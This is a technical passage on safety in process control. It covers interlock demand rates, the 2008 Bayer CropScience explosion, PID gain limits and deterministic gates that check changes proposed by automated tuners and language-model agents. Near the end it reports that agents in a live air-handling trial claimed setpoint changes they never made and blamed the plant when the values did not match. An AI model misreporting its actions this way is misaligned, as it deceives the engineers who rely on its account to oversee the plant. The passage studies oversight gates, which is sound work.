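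The figure of 0.1 demands a year was already close to the lowest rate a plant may assume. Unless the control system meets the safety standard, IEC requires designers to assume at least one dangerous control failure per 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years. The standard also limits the credit for ordinary control as a protective layer to a tenfold reduction in risk, and Kenexis confirms that the current edition keeps this limit. Designers therefore cannot claim more credit for the control system because its tuner has an excellent record, even though a tuner can easily raise the real demand rate above the assumed one.

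Designers must write down the demand rate they assumed, so plant staff can compare it with the actual rate when the tuner is running. This check is slow because even if the true rate has risen to one a year, there is a 37 per cent chance of no demands in the first year. High-pressure alarms are more frequent, so a rise in their number would give an earlier warning.

The multiplication overestimates accidents when demands are frequent. At ten demands a year it gives 0.088 accidents a year, but the interlock fails dangerously only 0.0175 times a year. The error comes from counting every demand during one undetected failure as a separate accident, when the first would wreck the reactor or at least expose the fault. Even at one demand a year, counting only the first demand during each failure gives about 0.0065 accidents a year instead of 0.0088, so the true increase in the example is closer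 to eightfold.

IEC puts the boundary at one demand a year. Above that, designers should normally use the failure rate, in failures per hour, and ignore the test interval. The reactor's rate of 2 failures per million hours falls in the SIL 1 band. A tuner that pushes the demand rate past once a year can therefore lower an interlock from SIL 2 to SIL 1 even though the interlock hasn't changed.

### What the interlock misses

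Like the tank's steam trip, the pressure interlock has no input for the gain Kp. A bad gain may make the pressure swing between 4 and 8 bar every few minutes. These swings wear out valves and spoil product, but the pressure never reaches 9 bar, so the interlock does not trip.

A trip doesn't remove the bad gain either. When someone resets the interlock and restarts the reactor, the controller will use the same settings unless the restart procedure restores ones that engineers have already verified. If the interlock holds a valve that the controller normally moves, the controller's commands have no effect on the process during the shutdown. A tuner that keeps learning may take the lack of response as a sign that the gain is too low and raise it further. The tuner needs read-only access to the interlock's status so that it can stop adjusting during a trip.

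Interlocks also protect only against hazards that someone has identified. The reactor's pressure trip does not protect against a build-up of unreacted material in a cold vessel, because the pressure may look normal until the reaction accelerates. IEC asks designers to look for states that are safe individually but dangerous in combination, such as several vessels venting to the same flare at once. Installing the same tuner on five units creates a common cause for them to trip together, which a hazard study done before the tuner was installed may not cover.

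A faulty sensor can defeat both the controller and the interlock if they share it. In one of the faults that Vyas and Mercangöz simulate, the controller's pressure reading is 1.2 bar too low, so with a setpoint of 3.0 bar, the controller drives the true pressure toward 4.2 bar. Their interlocks use the true pressure and act at 4.00 bar. If the interlocks used the controller's sensor, they would not act until the true pressure reached 5.2 bar. IEC prohibits such sharing unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable, and Kenexis says the analysis has to be numerical.

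Even a correct interlock output may have no effect on the plant. In another simulated fault, the interlock signals the hydrogen vent to open fully, but the vent can reach only 20 per cent of its opening. A tuner can contribute to such failures on a real plant if its gains keep a shared valve constantly moving and wear it out.

Even when an interlock works as intended, the plant has to restart after the stop. Vyas and Mercangöz assume that each simulated stop costs $20,000, of which $15,000 is for the restart. The physical risk of restarting is harder to price. During start-up, the process passes through temperatures and flows that it rarely reaches otherwise, often with some of the protection suspended.

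### The Bayer CropScience explosion

On 28 August 2008, an explosion occurred at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, while a unit that made the insecticide methomyl was restarting after long maintenance. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, published its findings in *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011). One vessel in the unit, the residue treater, broke down leftover methomyl in hot solvent. A permissive was supposed to keep methomyl out of the vessel until operators had filled it with clean solvent and heated it to a minimum temperature.

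CSB (2011) named the deliberate overriding of this interlock as a principal cause. Operators were dealing with several equipment faults at once and forgot to add the solvent. With the interlock bypassed, nothing stopped them from feeding in concentrated methomyl and starting a reaction they could not control. The preliminary findings (CSB, 2009) listed two bypassed interlocks, one for minimum temperature and one for minimum circulation flow, and a feed valve in manual mode. The relief valves opened, but the vessel still ruptured and released about 2,500 gallons of liquid. Two workers died and eight people were injured.

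Staff had also bypassed the interlock during earlier operations, and managers knew. CSB found that the company, under pressure to resume production, had started the unit too early, before it had finished calibrating the computers. The plant had recently upgraded its control system, and CSB later noted that the control board was not properly configured for it. No learned software was involved, but a plant that adds a tuner is also changing its control system, and it may be relying on interlocks that its staff are used to bypassing.

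Short bypasses can add more risk than hardware failures do. If the reactor's interlock is bypassed for 1 per cent of the year, less than four days, its failure probability rises from 0.0088 to about 0.019, which more than doubles the risk. This calculation assumes that demands on the interlock are no more likely during the bypass than at other times. At Bayer, the bypass coincided with a start-up, when demands were much more likely.

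### Tight trips and nuisance trips

A trip set closer to normal operation acts earlier and leaves more room for a slow valve or an optimistic plant model, but it also stops the plant unnecessarily more often. Suppose each day's highest pressure is normally distributed with a mean of 7 bar and a standard deviation of 0.5 bar. Ordinary swings would then reach a trip set at 9 bar about once in 86 years, one at 8.5 bar about once every two years, and one at 8 bar about eight times a year. Most of those swings would have subsided on their own, so operators would reasonably call the resulting shutdowns nuisance trips.

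A tuner can cause nuisance trips even if no one changes the trip setting. If its gains raise the standard deviation of the pressure from 0.5 to 0.7 bar, the trip at 9 bar goes off about every 15 months instead of once in 86 years. The 86-year figure was probably too long already, because real pressure records often have more extreme peaks than a normal distribution would give.

Staff who have restarted a plant several times after false trips have an obvious reason to bypass the interlock. The evidence that they do so comes mostly from engineers' experience, and in its summary of the Bayer case, CSB blames production pressure, not false trips. Marszal describes a related reaction at a refinery that had bought equipment to test its shutoff valves by moving them slightly while the plant ran. The operators refused to let the tests disturb their process, and the equipment stayed on a loading dock.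 He also says that some designers leave out bypasses because they fear abuse, so a failed valve can't be repaired without shutting down the plant.

The IEC standard treats false trips as a problem to control, and requires the design specification to state a maximum rate for them. The remedy depends on the cause. Two-of-three voting deals with false readings and lets the plant keep a tight trip setting. It does not prevent trips from real pressure swings, because all three transmitters will correctly report them. For those, the plant should first return to the previous gains, since raising the trip setting would reduce the safety margin to accommodate a bad tuner. Whenever anyone bypasses an interlock, the tuner for that part of the plant should stop making changes until the interlock is back in service.

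## Which controller gains are safe, and how does the answer depend on the plant model?

An interlock can respond to a bad gain only after the process has gone wrong, so engineers have to work out beforehand which gains a loop can tolerate. For that they need a plant model, a mathematical description of how the process responds to its inputs. The usual model of a single loop has three numbers:

G(s) = K·e^(−θs) / (Ts + 1)

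The process gain K is the final change in the measurement for each unit of valve movement. Once the dead time θ has passed, the measurement takes one time constant, T, to cover 63 per cent of its total change. (The variable s comes from the Laplace transform, which turns differential equations into algebra.)

A step test measures K, θ and T. On a small, fictional water heater, an operator puts the controller in manual and opens the steam valve by 5 percentage points. The temperature doesn't change for the first 20 seconds. It then climbs, is up by 3.2 °C 120 seconds after the valve was opened, and settles 5 °C above where it began. K is therefore 1 °C per point, θ is 20 seconds and T is 100 seconds. The operator doesn't have to wait for the temperature to settle. Skogestad and Grimholt (2012), in *The SIMC Method for Smooth PID Controller Tuning*, suggest stopping after about ten dead times,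 or 200 seconds on the heater, and extending the curve by hand.

Few real processes match this model exactly. One of Skogestad and Grimholt's examples has seven lags and no true dead time. Fitting the model to it in two ways gave dead times of 1.47 and 1.67 and time constants of 2.5 and 3.0, but the resulting controller gains differed by only 6 per cent. A rough model is often good enough for tuning, as long as the plant doesn't change much after the test.

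### Gain margin and phase margin

If the heater's steam valve moves back and forth in a slow wave, the temperature follows with a lag. The controller normally opposes such swings. But as the wave gets faster, the lag takes up more of each cycle, and at one frequency the correction arrives half a cycle late and reinforces the swing. The swing dies out if it shrinks on each trip round the loop at that frequency, but the loop is unstable if it grows.

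The gain margin is the factor by which the total gain around the loop can rise before this happens. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees, that the loop can take at the frequency where a swing comes back at its original size. Writing L(s) for the controller and process together:

gain margin = 1 / |L(jω₁)|, where L has a phase of −180° at frequency ω₁

phase margin = 180° + phase of L(jω₂), where |L| = 1 at frequency ω₂

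Process engineers usually write the proportional-integral law as u = Kc·(e + (1/Ti)·∫e dt). Kc is the same gain as the tank's Kp, and the integral time Ti equals Kp/Ki. Setting Ti equal to T cancels the lag in the process and leaves L(s) = K·Kc·e^(−θs)/(Ts). The integral term contributes 90° of lag at every frequency, and the dead time contributes the other 90° at a frequency of π/(2θ). The size of L at that frequency gives:

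gain margin = πT / (2θ·K·Kc)

### The SIMC rule

Sigurd Skogestad, a Norwegian chemical engineer, published a widely taught rule for choosing Kc and Ti, which Skogestad (2004), in *Simple analytic rules for model reduction and PID controller tuning*, derives from the three-number model. Engineers call it SIMC, for simplified internal model control:

Kc = T / (K·(τc + θ)), and Ti = the smaller of T and 4(τc + θ)

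The engineer chooses τc, the time constant of the response with the controller running. For tight control, the recommended value is τc = θ, which gives Kc = 2.5 and Ti = 100 seconds on the heater. The gain margin is then 3.14 and the phase margin is 61°, both well above the typical minimums of 1.7 and 30° that Skogestad and Grimholt cite.

The formula multiplies K by θ, so a loop that tolerates either change alone may not tolerate both. The last column uses a lower gain, for the reason given in the next calculation.

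| Heater condition, with T at 100 s | Gain margin at Kc = 2.5 | Gain margin at Kc = 1.74 |
|---|---|---|
| K = 1, θ = 20 s | 3.14 | 4.51 |
| K doubles to 2 | 1.57 | 2.26 |
| θ doubles to 40 s | 1.57 | 2.26 |
| Both double | 0.79 (unstable) | 1.13 |
| K = 1.5, θ = 30 s | 1.40 | 2.01 |

### A gain limit for an uncertain plant

Suppose repeated step tests show that K can reach 1.5 and θ can reach 30 seconds, and the engineers want a gain margin of at least 2 even then. Turning the formula around gives the largest gain they can allow:

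Kc ≤ 100π / (2 × 30 × 1.5 × 2) ≈ 1.74

A tuner on this heater could then have an upper gain limit of 1.74. The SIMC gain of 2.5 would still be stable in the worst case, but its margin of 1.40 would be below the usual minimum. The lower gain slows the heater's response, raising τc from 20 to about 37 seconds.

The 1.74 limit is valid only in the modelled region, the range of operating conditions for which engineers have checked the plant model and the limits derived from it. The limit also depends on several assumptions that a tuner or the plant can violate.

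The calculation holds T at 100 seconds. In an idealised stirred heater, halving the water flow doubles T as well as K and θ, so the margin at Kc = 2.5 falls to 1.40 rather than the 0.79 calculated with T fixed. A fall in T can reduce the margin. If T fell to 50 seconds while K was 1.5 and θ was 30 seconds, a gain of 1.74 would have a margin of only 1.15.

The limit also assumes that Ti stays at 100 seconds. A tuner that kept Kc at 1.74 but shortened Ti to 28 seconds would bring the worst-case plant to the edge of instability, and a check on Kc alone would accept every change.

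The model also omits valve stiction. A sticky valve doesn't move until the controller's output has changed enough, then jumps, which can keep a loop cycling at a gain well within its limit. The formula doesn't cover saturation either, when the valve is fully open or closed and cannot respond. Skogestad and Grimholt account for the control computer's sampling interval by adding half of it to the dead time. A computer that acted every 10 seconds would cut the heater's original margin from 3.14 to 2.5.

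### Why a box of gains is only an approximation

An operating envelope sets a separate range for each gain, so the allowed gains form a box, but the set of stable gains usually has a different shape.

On the heater in its original condition, the loop is stable up to a Kc of about 8.3 with Ki at the SIMC value of 0.025, and up to a Ki of about 0.15 with Kc at 2.5. At Kc = 8, the largest stable Ki is only 0.064. Limits of 8 for Kc and 0.1 for Ki, set by testing each gain separately, would therefore allow an unstable combination.

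Adding the derivative gain makes the stable region harder to describe. Martelli (2008), in *Stability of PID-Controlled Linear Time-Delay Feedback Systems*, shows that at each proportional gain, the stable integral and derivative gains lie where a finite number of triangles overlap. Gülgönül (2026), in *From Stabilizing Regions to Certified Controllers*, points out that the derivative gain also has an upper limit, because an ideal PID controller on a plant like the heater requires K·Kd to be less than T. The recent method that his preprint examines omits this restriction. He recommends leaving out the derivative term or filtering it properly.

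The set of stable gains can be split into two separate regions. For a benchmark plant without dead time, Gülgönül found stable controllers with Kp either between −1.870 and −1.556 or between 0.316 and 0.533. For Kp values between these two ranges, no choice of Ki and Kd stabilizes the plant. A tuner moving in small steps from one region to the other would therefore have to pass through unstable settings.

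Engineers can get around the problem in two ways. They can fit a simpler shape entirely inside the stable set, as *Simple Approximations of Semialgebraic Sets and their Applications to Control* (2015) does with polynomials for a sixth-order plant. This excludes some stable gains but admits no unstable ones, provided the model is right. Or they can test each proposed combination of gains. Mishra, Wu and Xu (2026) did this for simulated robot joints in *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation*, combining an exact stability test for the proportional and integral gains with a short simulation to catch excessive overshoot and constant saturation. Their screen rejected 11.6 per cent of random gains within the bounds they had set. That percentage depends on the bounds, and some of the rejected gains may have been stable but badly behaved.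 They describe the stability test as valid only for the nominal model.

Stable gains can still give poor control, so a tuner needs more than a stability check. For a plant whose dead time is half its time constant, Gülgönül searched the stable set for the gains that give the fastest response without overshoot and found Kp = 0.90 and Ki = 0.85. The simple SIMC rule gives similar gains for the same plant, Kp = 1 and Ki = 1.

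### When too little gain is unsafe

Lowering the gain, most people's instinct when a loop performs poorly, makes instability less likely on the heater but can cause it in some reactors. If a reaction gives off more heat as it warms and the jacket can't carry the extra heat away, the temperature will run away unless the controller acts strongly enough.

Such a reactor might have the model K·e^(−θs)/(Ts − 1), with a minus sign where the heater has a plus. With K = 1, T = 100 seconds and θ = 20 seconds, a proportional controller is stable only for Kc between 1 and about 7.2. Martelli's analysis gives the same lower limit, since K·Kc must exceed 1 in magnitude for plants of this type. If deposits on the jacket halved K, the minimum Kc would double to 2, and a previously safe gain of 1.5 would no longer stabilize the reactor. A longer dead time lowers the upper limit, and once θ reaches T, no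 proportional gain can stabilize the reactor.

Plants that are stable without a controller need a minimum gain too, because a slow controller lets disturbances push the process out of its operating envelope. Skogestad and Grimholt give a simple estimate:

smallest Kc = valve movement needed to cancel the disturbance / largest allowed deviation

If a slug of cold feed requires 10 more points of steam and the heater may deviate by 8 °C, Kc should be at least 1.25, which leaves a usable range of 1.25 to 1.74. If the product tolerates a deviation of only 5 °C, Kc should be at least 2, which is above the upper limit, so no gain satisfies both requirements. A better tuner can't fix this, but the engineers could reduce the dead time by moving the thermometer closer to the coil. Cutting the longest dead time from 30 to 20 seconds would raise the upper limit to about 2.6.

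Reducing Kc can also cause slow swings in processes that don't settle by themselves, such as the level in a tank. Skogestad shows in *PID tuning using the SIMC rule* that avoiding these swings requires k′·Kc·Ti to be at least 4, where k′ is the slope of the response per unit of valve movement. A tuner that halves Kc on a level loop at this limit should therefore also double Ti. If it mistakes the swings for a sign of too much gain and lowers Kc again, they get worse.

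### Interacting loops in a grinding mill

The heater's limits assume that no other controller affects it. Many loops do affect each other, and the process gain for one controller then depends on the actions of the others.

van Niekerk, le Roux and Craig (2025), in *Reinforcement learning based automatic tuning of PID controllers*, studied this problem on a simulated ore-grinding mill, using a model that earlier work had checked against plant data. Ground ore leaves the mill as slurry, collects in a sump, and goes to a cyclone that separates fine particles from coarse ones. One controller adjusts the flow to the cyclone to control particle size. A second adds water to the sump to control its level, and a third adjusts the ore feed to control how full the mill is.

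Pumping more slurry to the cyclone increases the proportion of fine particles and lowers the sump level. The sump controller then adds water, which increases the proportion of fines further. Calculated from the published linear model, ignoring the third loop, the steady-state gain of the particle-size loop is about 57 per cent higher when the sump controller is holding the level than when it is in manual. The sump controller's gains determine how much of that increase remains at the frequency that decides stability. A tuner that changes those gains can therefore change the particle-size loop's stability margin without changing that loop's settings.

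The researchers first used the SIMC rules to compute a gain and an integral time for each of the three controllers. They then applied μ-analysis to all three loops together. This method normally finds how far a plant can differ from its model before the worst combination of differences makes the loops unstable, but here the researchers held the plant model fixed and treated the six controller settings as uncertain. Within the resulting ranges, each setting could rise or fall by a factor of about 2.5, and a reinforcement-learning agent could choose any combination of values.

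For the sump controller, SIMC gave a gain of 34.18 and the permitted range was 13.53 to 86.29. The agent chose gains between 85.1 and 85.3, within 1.4 per cent of the maximum. The limits are based on the worst combination of all six settings, and several of the agent's other choices were well away from their limits, so the 1.4 per cent is not the mill's distance from instability. In the linear model, the sump loop on its own has no dead time and would be stable at any positive gain, so its maximum comes from analysing the three loops together.

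The more serious weakness is that the ranges extend to the model's instability threshold, and the analysis assumes the model is exact. A similar calculation on the heater, with Ti fixed at 100 seconds, would permit any Kc up to 7.85, which is 4.5 times the limit of 1.74. At that gain, the loop would be badly unstable if K rose to 1.5 and θ to 30 seconds.

van Niekerk and colleagues chose wide ranges because they are more likely to contain the best settings. They also argue that shutdown systems make equipment damage unlikely if a loop does become unstable, although that would use the interlock as a routine part of tuning and raise its demand rate. They acknowledge that the limits apply only near the operating point of the linear model, and recommend keeping test steps small enough to stay there. The simulated training produced no unstable responses. They also had linear models for three other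 operating points, but derived the limits from the nominal one alone. Engineers preparing a real mill could treat the plant and the settings as uncertain in the same analysis, which would give narrower ranges with some allowance for model error.

### Gain scheduling

A single cautious gain has to suit every condition in the modelled region. Gain scheduling, an established alternative, stores several sets of gains and selects among them using a measured variable. On the idealised stirred heater, that variable could be the water flow:

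| Water flow | K | T | θ | Kc | Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 100 s | 20 s | 2.5 | 100 s |
| 75% | 1.33 | 133 s | 27 s | 1.9 | 133 s |
| 50% | 2.0 | 200 s | 40 s | 1.25 | 200 s |

These are SIMC settings with τc equal to θ, so the margin is about 3.14 in every row. If the full-flow settings were left in place at half flow, the margin would fall to 1.40. It would fall by the same amount if the flowmeter stuck at 100 per cent, because the schedule relies on the flowmeter reading.

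The margins in the table also assume that the flow stays constant long enough for the heater to respond. If the flow swings every minute or two, about as fast as the temperature loop responds, the row-by-row calculation no longer guarantees stability. Engineers therefore schedule gains on variables that change slowly compared with the loop, and they often filter the measurement and interpolate between rows. Scheduling on the controlled temperature is riskier because each gain change then affects the variable that selects the next gain.

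The agent in the grinding-mill study worked much like a schedule, picking one set of gains for each new setpoint and holding them while the mill responded. Van Niekerk and colleagues compare it to a look-up table. The settings differed by no more than about 2 per cent across the three operating points, so this mill hardly needed a schedule, but the researchers expect the approach to help more on strongly nonlinear processes. They also repeat an earlier warning against letting such an agent update the gains at every time step. Engineers can check every row of a table before the plant uses it, but not every set of gains from a tuner that continually produces new ones. Rapid switching can also destabilise a loop even when each set of gains is stable on its own.

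## How does a bounded-change gate decide whether to accept a new setting?

A bounded-change gate puts each new setting through a fixed series of checks between the tuner and the controller. The checks determine how quickly the tuner may approach the upper limit of 1.74 on the water heater's gain, and whether it may act while an operator is dealing with an upset. The limit alone doesn't specify either. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), which tests such gates on language-model agents, defines a gate as a function that takes the requested action, its details and the current state of the system, and returns either "allow" or "reject". The function contains no language model, so the same request under the same conditions always gets the same answer.

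### The checks in order

Suppose the heater's product tolerates a deviation of 9 °C, which lets Kc go as low as 1.11. Engineers have also verified a fallback gain of 1.20, to which the controller returns when they don't trust the tuner. With invented figures for the other limits, the gate could work like this:

1. Refuse any request for a setting other than Kc. The integral time Ti stays at 100 seconds.
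2. Refuse if the loop is in manual, a trip or bypass is active, the thermometer reading is frozen or implausible, or the steam valve is fully open or closed.
3. Refuse if an operator has changed anything on the heater in the past four hours.
4. Refuse if the last change was less than 30 minutes ago.
5. Keep the new value between 1.11 and 1.74.
6. Keep the step within 10 per cent of the present value.
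7. Keep the new value within 15 per cent of every value that Kc has had in the past hour, and within 25 per cent of every value in the past 24 hours.
8. Write the value to the controller, read it back, and log the request, the result and the reason.
9. Return to 1.20 if the temperature starts to swing or the value read back is wrong.

*Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) describes a similar gate on a real air-handling plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The gate first checks whether the setting is permitted, whether the value is in range and whether people have made recent changes. It then checks the step size, the hourly and cumulative change, and the waiting time.

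The plant's condition matters because a change that is harmless in steady running may be harmful during an upset. Vyas and Mercangöz classify the state of their simulated acetone plant as normal, upset or emergency. In their rule-checked configurations, an agent cannot change a setpoint after a plant trip. At other times, it must first show that the loop is in automatic and that the loop's measurement has been verified.

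The check for human activity keeps a tuner from working against an operator, but a second program could also write to the same controller. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, recommend a lock that only one program can hold at a time. Their advice comes from the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility in Illinois. The lock should be placed at the closest point that agents, operator screens and scripts all share, because a lock inside the agent's own software has no effect on other programs. An operator must be able to revoke it immediately.

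A suitable step limit depends on the equipment. *APEXA* (2026), an assistant for X-ray experiments, runs five checks before every motor command, including checks on limit switches, speed and moves of more than half the motor's range. Its safety tests used four language models and a simulated motor controller. A half-range threshold may suit a motor with switches at the ends of its travel. On the heater, where the gain Kc has no limit switch, the same threshold would let Kc jump by 26 per cent from 1.20.

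Reading the value back catches writes that the controller rounded, rejected or never received. Du and colleagues point out that a missing reply doesn't prove that the equipment didn't act on the request, so the gate should read Kc before trying again. It should also send the absolute value, 1.452, so that repeating the write is harmless. Sending "raise by 10 per cent" twice would set Kc to 1.597 instead.

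### Two days on the heater

Suppose the tuner asks for a full 10 per cent increase each time, starting from 1.20.

| Time | Value after a 10% step | Most the 24-hour limit allows | Value written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 08:00 | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.32 |
| Day 1, 10:00 | 1.452 | 1.50 | 1.452 |
| Day 1, 12:00 | 1.597 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Day 2, 09:00 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Day 2, 11:00 | 1.815 | 1.815 | 1.74 |

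The cumulative limit holds Kc to 1.50 at the third step, although the step rule alone would allow 1.597. On the second day, the absolute limit becomes the tightest constraint. The hourly limit would restrict changes if the tuner made a request every 30 minutes, because two full steps would raise Kc by 21 per cent within an hour.

Small details in the cumulative rule greatly affect how quickly a setting can change. If the allowance reset at midnight instead of covering the past 24 hours, a tuner could raise the setting to 1.50 late in the evening and to 1.74 by about one in the morning, a total rise of 45 per cent in three hours.

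The heater's rule compares values, so a tuner could move between 1.20 and 1.32 all day without using up its allowance. Adding up the size of every move would prevent this, but it would also penalise tuners that need to experiment. *Reinforcement Learning based Design of Linear Fixed Structure Controllers* (Lawrence, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) describes a tuner that tries small random changes in opposite directions to find out which improves the response. Such a tuner might use up a day's allowance on trials and have none left to undo a bad change.

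### Clipping and refusing

At noon on the first day, the gate clipped the requested Kc of 1.597 to 1.50, the nearest value it could accept. A gate that rejected the request would have left Kc at 1.452 until the tuner output a value of 1.50 or less.

Clipping wastes fewer requests, but it can cause a tuner to learn the wrong effect of a setting. If the gate doesn't report the replacement, the tuner will attribute the heater's response at a gain of 1.50 to the requested gain of 1.597, and underestimate the effect of high gains. The gate therefore has to return the value it read back, and the tuner has to pair the response with that value.

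Clipping is riskier when a request contains several settings. In the level loop described earlier, the product k′·Kc·Ti must be at least 4 to avoid slow swings. A tuner might lower Kc by 10 per cent and lengthen Ti by a ninth, which keeps the product at 4. But if Ti is already at the top of its range, clipping leaves it there, and the product falls to 3.6. The gate should either refuse the pair or check the clipped pair again before writing it.

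The gate must reject a request when clipping it would not produce a sensible value, such as when the tuner specifies the wrong setting or the heater has just tripped.

Language-model agents can use an explanation of why a request was refused. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, the agent receives a structured message and may plan again, but the message covers only the first failed check, so an agent whose request has three faults may need three more attempts. Vyas and Mercangöz also return reasons and allow up to four proposals per decision. On the heater, a useful reply at noon would give the present gain (1.452), the limit that blocked the request, the largest value now permitted (1.50), and the time when a higher value might be possible. Telling the tuner the limits does little harm if it can't change them, since it could discover them by trial anyway.

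The gate's own code can also fail. When it does, *Reason Less, Verify More* lets the original request through so that a bug in a gate doesn't block legitimate work. Du and colleagues want requests outside an instrument's permitted envelope to fail closed, meaning they are stopped before they reach the hardware. A tuning gate should also fail closed when it crashes, because the heater's controller can keep running with its present gain.

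### Why the waiting time matters

One reason to wait between changes is that the tuner needs to measure the effect of its last change, which may not show on a steady loop until the next disturbance.

Waiting also prevents the instability that rapid switching between stable sets of gains can cause. Lawrence and colleagues gave this risk as a reason for updating their gains only after a complete step response.

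Hafstein and Tanwani (2023), in *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions*, use a standard example of two systems whose swings die out when either runs alone but can grow when a program switches between them. The first system stretches a swing by a factor of 1.41 during one quarter of its cycle and shrinks it again in the next. The second does the same, but stretches where the first shrinks. A program that switches every quarter-cycle, or 1.11 time units, can therefore always run the system that is stretching the swing. Damping removes only about a tenth of the swing in each quarter, so the swing grows by 27 per cent per switch and is about ten times larger after ten switches.

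The average dwell-time condition gives a waiting time that is long enough to rule this out:

τ > ln μ / λ

Here τ is the average time between changes. Each stable set of gains has its own Lyapunov function, which measures how far the loop is from rest and falls steadily while the loop runs under those gains. The rate λ is the slowest decay rate among these functions. Changing the gains also changes the function, so the measured value can rise even though the process hasn't moved. The factor μ is the largest such rise. Between changes the value is multiplied by at most e^(−λτ), and at the next change it is multiplied by at most μ. The swings die out overall if μ·e^(−λτ) is less than 1, which rearranges to the condition above.

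The function 2x² + y² works for the first example system and x² + 2y² for the second. These functions give μ = 2 and λ = 0.2, so an average wait of more than 3.47 time units is enough. Hafstein and Tanwani's two numerical methods use a more conservative form of the condition and give 5.19 and 4.53. All three waits are sufficient but may be longer than necessary.

Suppose engineers calculated μ = 4 and λ = 0.01 per second for the heater's permitted gains. The required average wait would be 139 seconds, well below the gate's 30 minutes. But μ and λ both come from the plant model, and if the real loop settled half as fast, the wait would double to 277 seconds. Small steps shorten the required wait because neighbouring gains usually have similar Lyapunov functions, which makes μ smaller. With μ = 1.2 and the original λ, the wait would be 18 seconds.

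If each setting gives a stable linear system, there is always some waiting time that keeps the system stable when every interval between changes is at least that long, as *Adaptive Control* (2024) explains. Requiring that wait only on average would allow several quick changes followed by a long pause. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) shows that a wait long enough as a minimum may be too short as an average. A gate that enforces the same minimum before every change avoids this problem and is easier to program.

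Returning to the fallback gains is also a switch. *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a tuner that switches to a baseline PID controller when a running performance score crosses a threshold. The process is still within a known distance of its setpoint at that point, and the deviation decays under the baseline controller. The proof covers a single switch and assumes that the baseline is stable on the plant. So once the heater has returned to 1.20, it should stay there until an engineer re-enables the tuner. Otherwise, control could alternate between the tuner and the fallback.

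### Changing the gain without moving the valve

A gain change can disturb the process even when the new gain is a good one. Suppose the heater is at its setpoint and the integral term is holding the steam valve 50 per cent open. Some controllers store the accumulated error and multiply it by Kc/Ti to get the valve position. In these controllers, raising Kc from 1.20 to 1.32 makes the valve jump to 55 per cent. On this heater, the extra 5 percentage points of valve opening would eventually warm the water by 5 °C if the controller didn't correct it. The tuner would then evaluate the new gain by its response to a disturbance that the gain change had caused.

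Bumpless transfer prevents the jump by recalculating the integral contribution, I, at the moment of the change:

I = u − b − Kc·e

Here u is the valve position just before the change, b is any fixed offset in the controller's output, Kc is the new gain and e is the present error. If the water is 2 °C too cold, the proportional term is 2.4 points with the old gain and the integral term is 47.6. The new gain raises the proportional term to 2.64 points, so the integral term drops to 47.36 and the valve stays at 50.

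Vyas and Mercangöz use this formula when a loop switches from manual to automatic. To prevent windup, they also freeze the integral term whenever it would push a saturated output further into saturation. If the valve is at a limit when the gains change, u should be its actual position, not the larger opening the controller commanded.

Another solution is to calculate only the change in valve position at each step and add it to the previous position. New gains then affect future movements but not the current position. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) demonstrates this by switching between a proportional-integral controller and another type without a jump in the output, both at steady state and during a response.

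This matters most during a return to the fallback gain. With the accumulated-error design, reducing the gain from 1.74 to 1.20 would move the valve from 50 to about 34 per cent when the loop was already performing badly. Bumpless transfer prevents that jump but does not make an unstable gain stable, so the gate still needs its other checks.

### Live runs on a Korean air-handling plant

Joo and Kim tested their gate with language-model agents on a plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. The plant uses commercial equipment, and several research groups run experiments on it every day. The agents changed setpoints, not controller gains.

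In each run, the agent could change only one setpoint. The researchers told it the goal but not which setpoint it could change or what the limits were, so it had to learn both from refusals. In eight runs, the agent had to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber from below −24 °C to between −24 and −21 °C. In the other six, it had to warm the chamber by about 0.6 °C, and a rise of 0.3 to 0.9 °C counted as success.

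The agents reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs. All eight dew-point runs succeeded within 21 minutes of the first accepted command, and four of the six temperature runs did so within 65 minutes. Both failed runs started with the chamber unusually warm after daytime experiments. In one the agent issued no command for three hours, and the other ended after 41 minutes, so it is unclear from either run whether the target was achievable.

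The gate received 61 commands and refused 25:

| Reason for refusal | Commands |
|---|---|
| Setpoint not allowed in that run | 15 |
| Cumulative change limit | 9 |
| Step too large | 1 |

Eleven of the 15 wrong-setpoint requests named the chilled-water temperature. These requests were reasonable because, according to the plant's own operating knowledge, it should be adjusted together with the supply-air temperature. An agent that understands how the equipment fits together will try to change other parts of it. Telling the agent the permitted setpoint at the start would probably have prevented many of these refusals.

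The log also showed that in at least four runs, the agent reported setpoint changes it had never made. During one temperature run, an agent issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, giving read-back values for four of them. When it twice found the setpoint unchanged, it attributed this to the plant. An engineer who relied on that agent's account could have attributed the chamber's behaviour to changes that never took place. Joo and Kim conclude that the gate's log, not the agent's account, should be the record of what happened.

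The gate worked in these runs, since every setpoint change went through it and every run ended with the original setpoint restored. But the runs tested only some of its checks. Nobody wrote to the plant during a run, so the check for recent human activity had no activity to detect, and none of the 25 refusals came from the hourly limit or the waiting time. The success rate is also weak evidence about how the gate would handle gains, because the dew point responded to a new setpoint within minutes, while the effects of a bad gain may not show until the next disturbance.

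### An interface without access to gains

Vyas and Mercangöz don't let their agents tune controllers. The agents can change the setpoint of any of eight control loops within a fixed range, change the feed rate, start a standby pump, operate auxiliary equipment such as emergency cooling, or do nothing. A plan may contain up to three commands. The interface has no command for changing a controller's gains or a protection threshold, so even a persuasive explanation from the agent can't get such a change accepted.

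The researchers warn that keeping setpoints within their permitted ranges doesn't guarantee a safe result. In one simulation, a drum that collected liquid from the distillation column began to leak. The agent lowered the drum's level setpoint, and the controller withdrew more liquid to reach it. With only the basic interface checks in place, the plant tripped after about 23 minutes, compared with about 46 minutes without the agent.

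### What gets through, and what gets stuck

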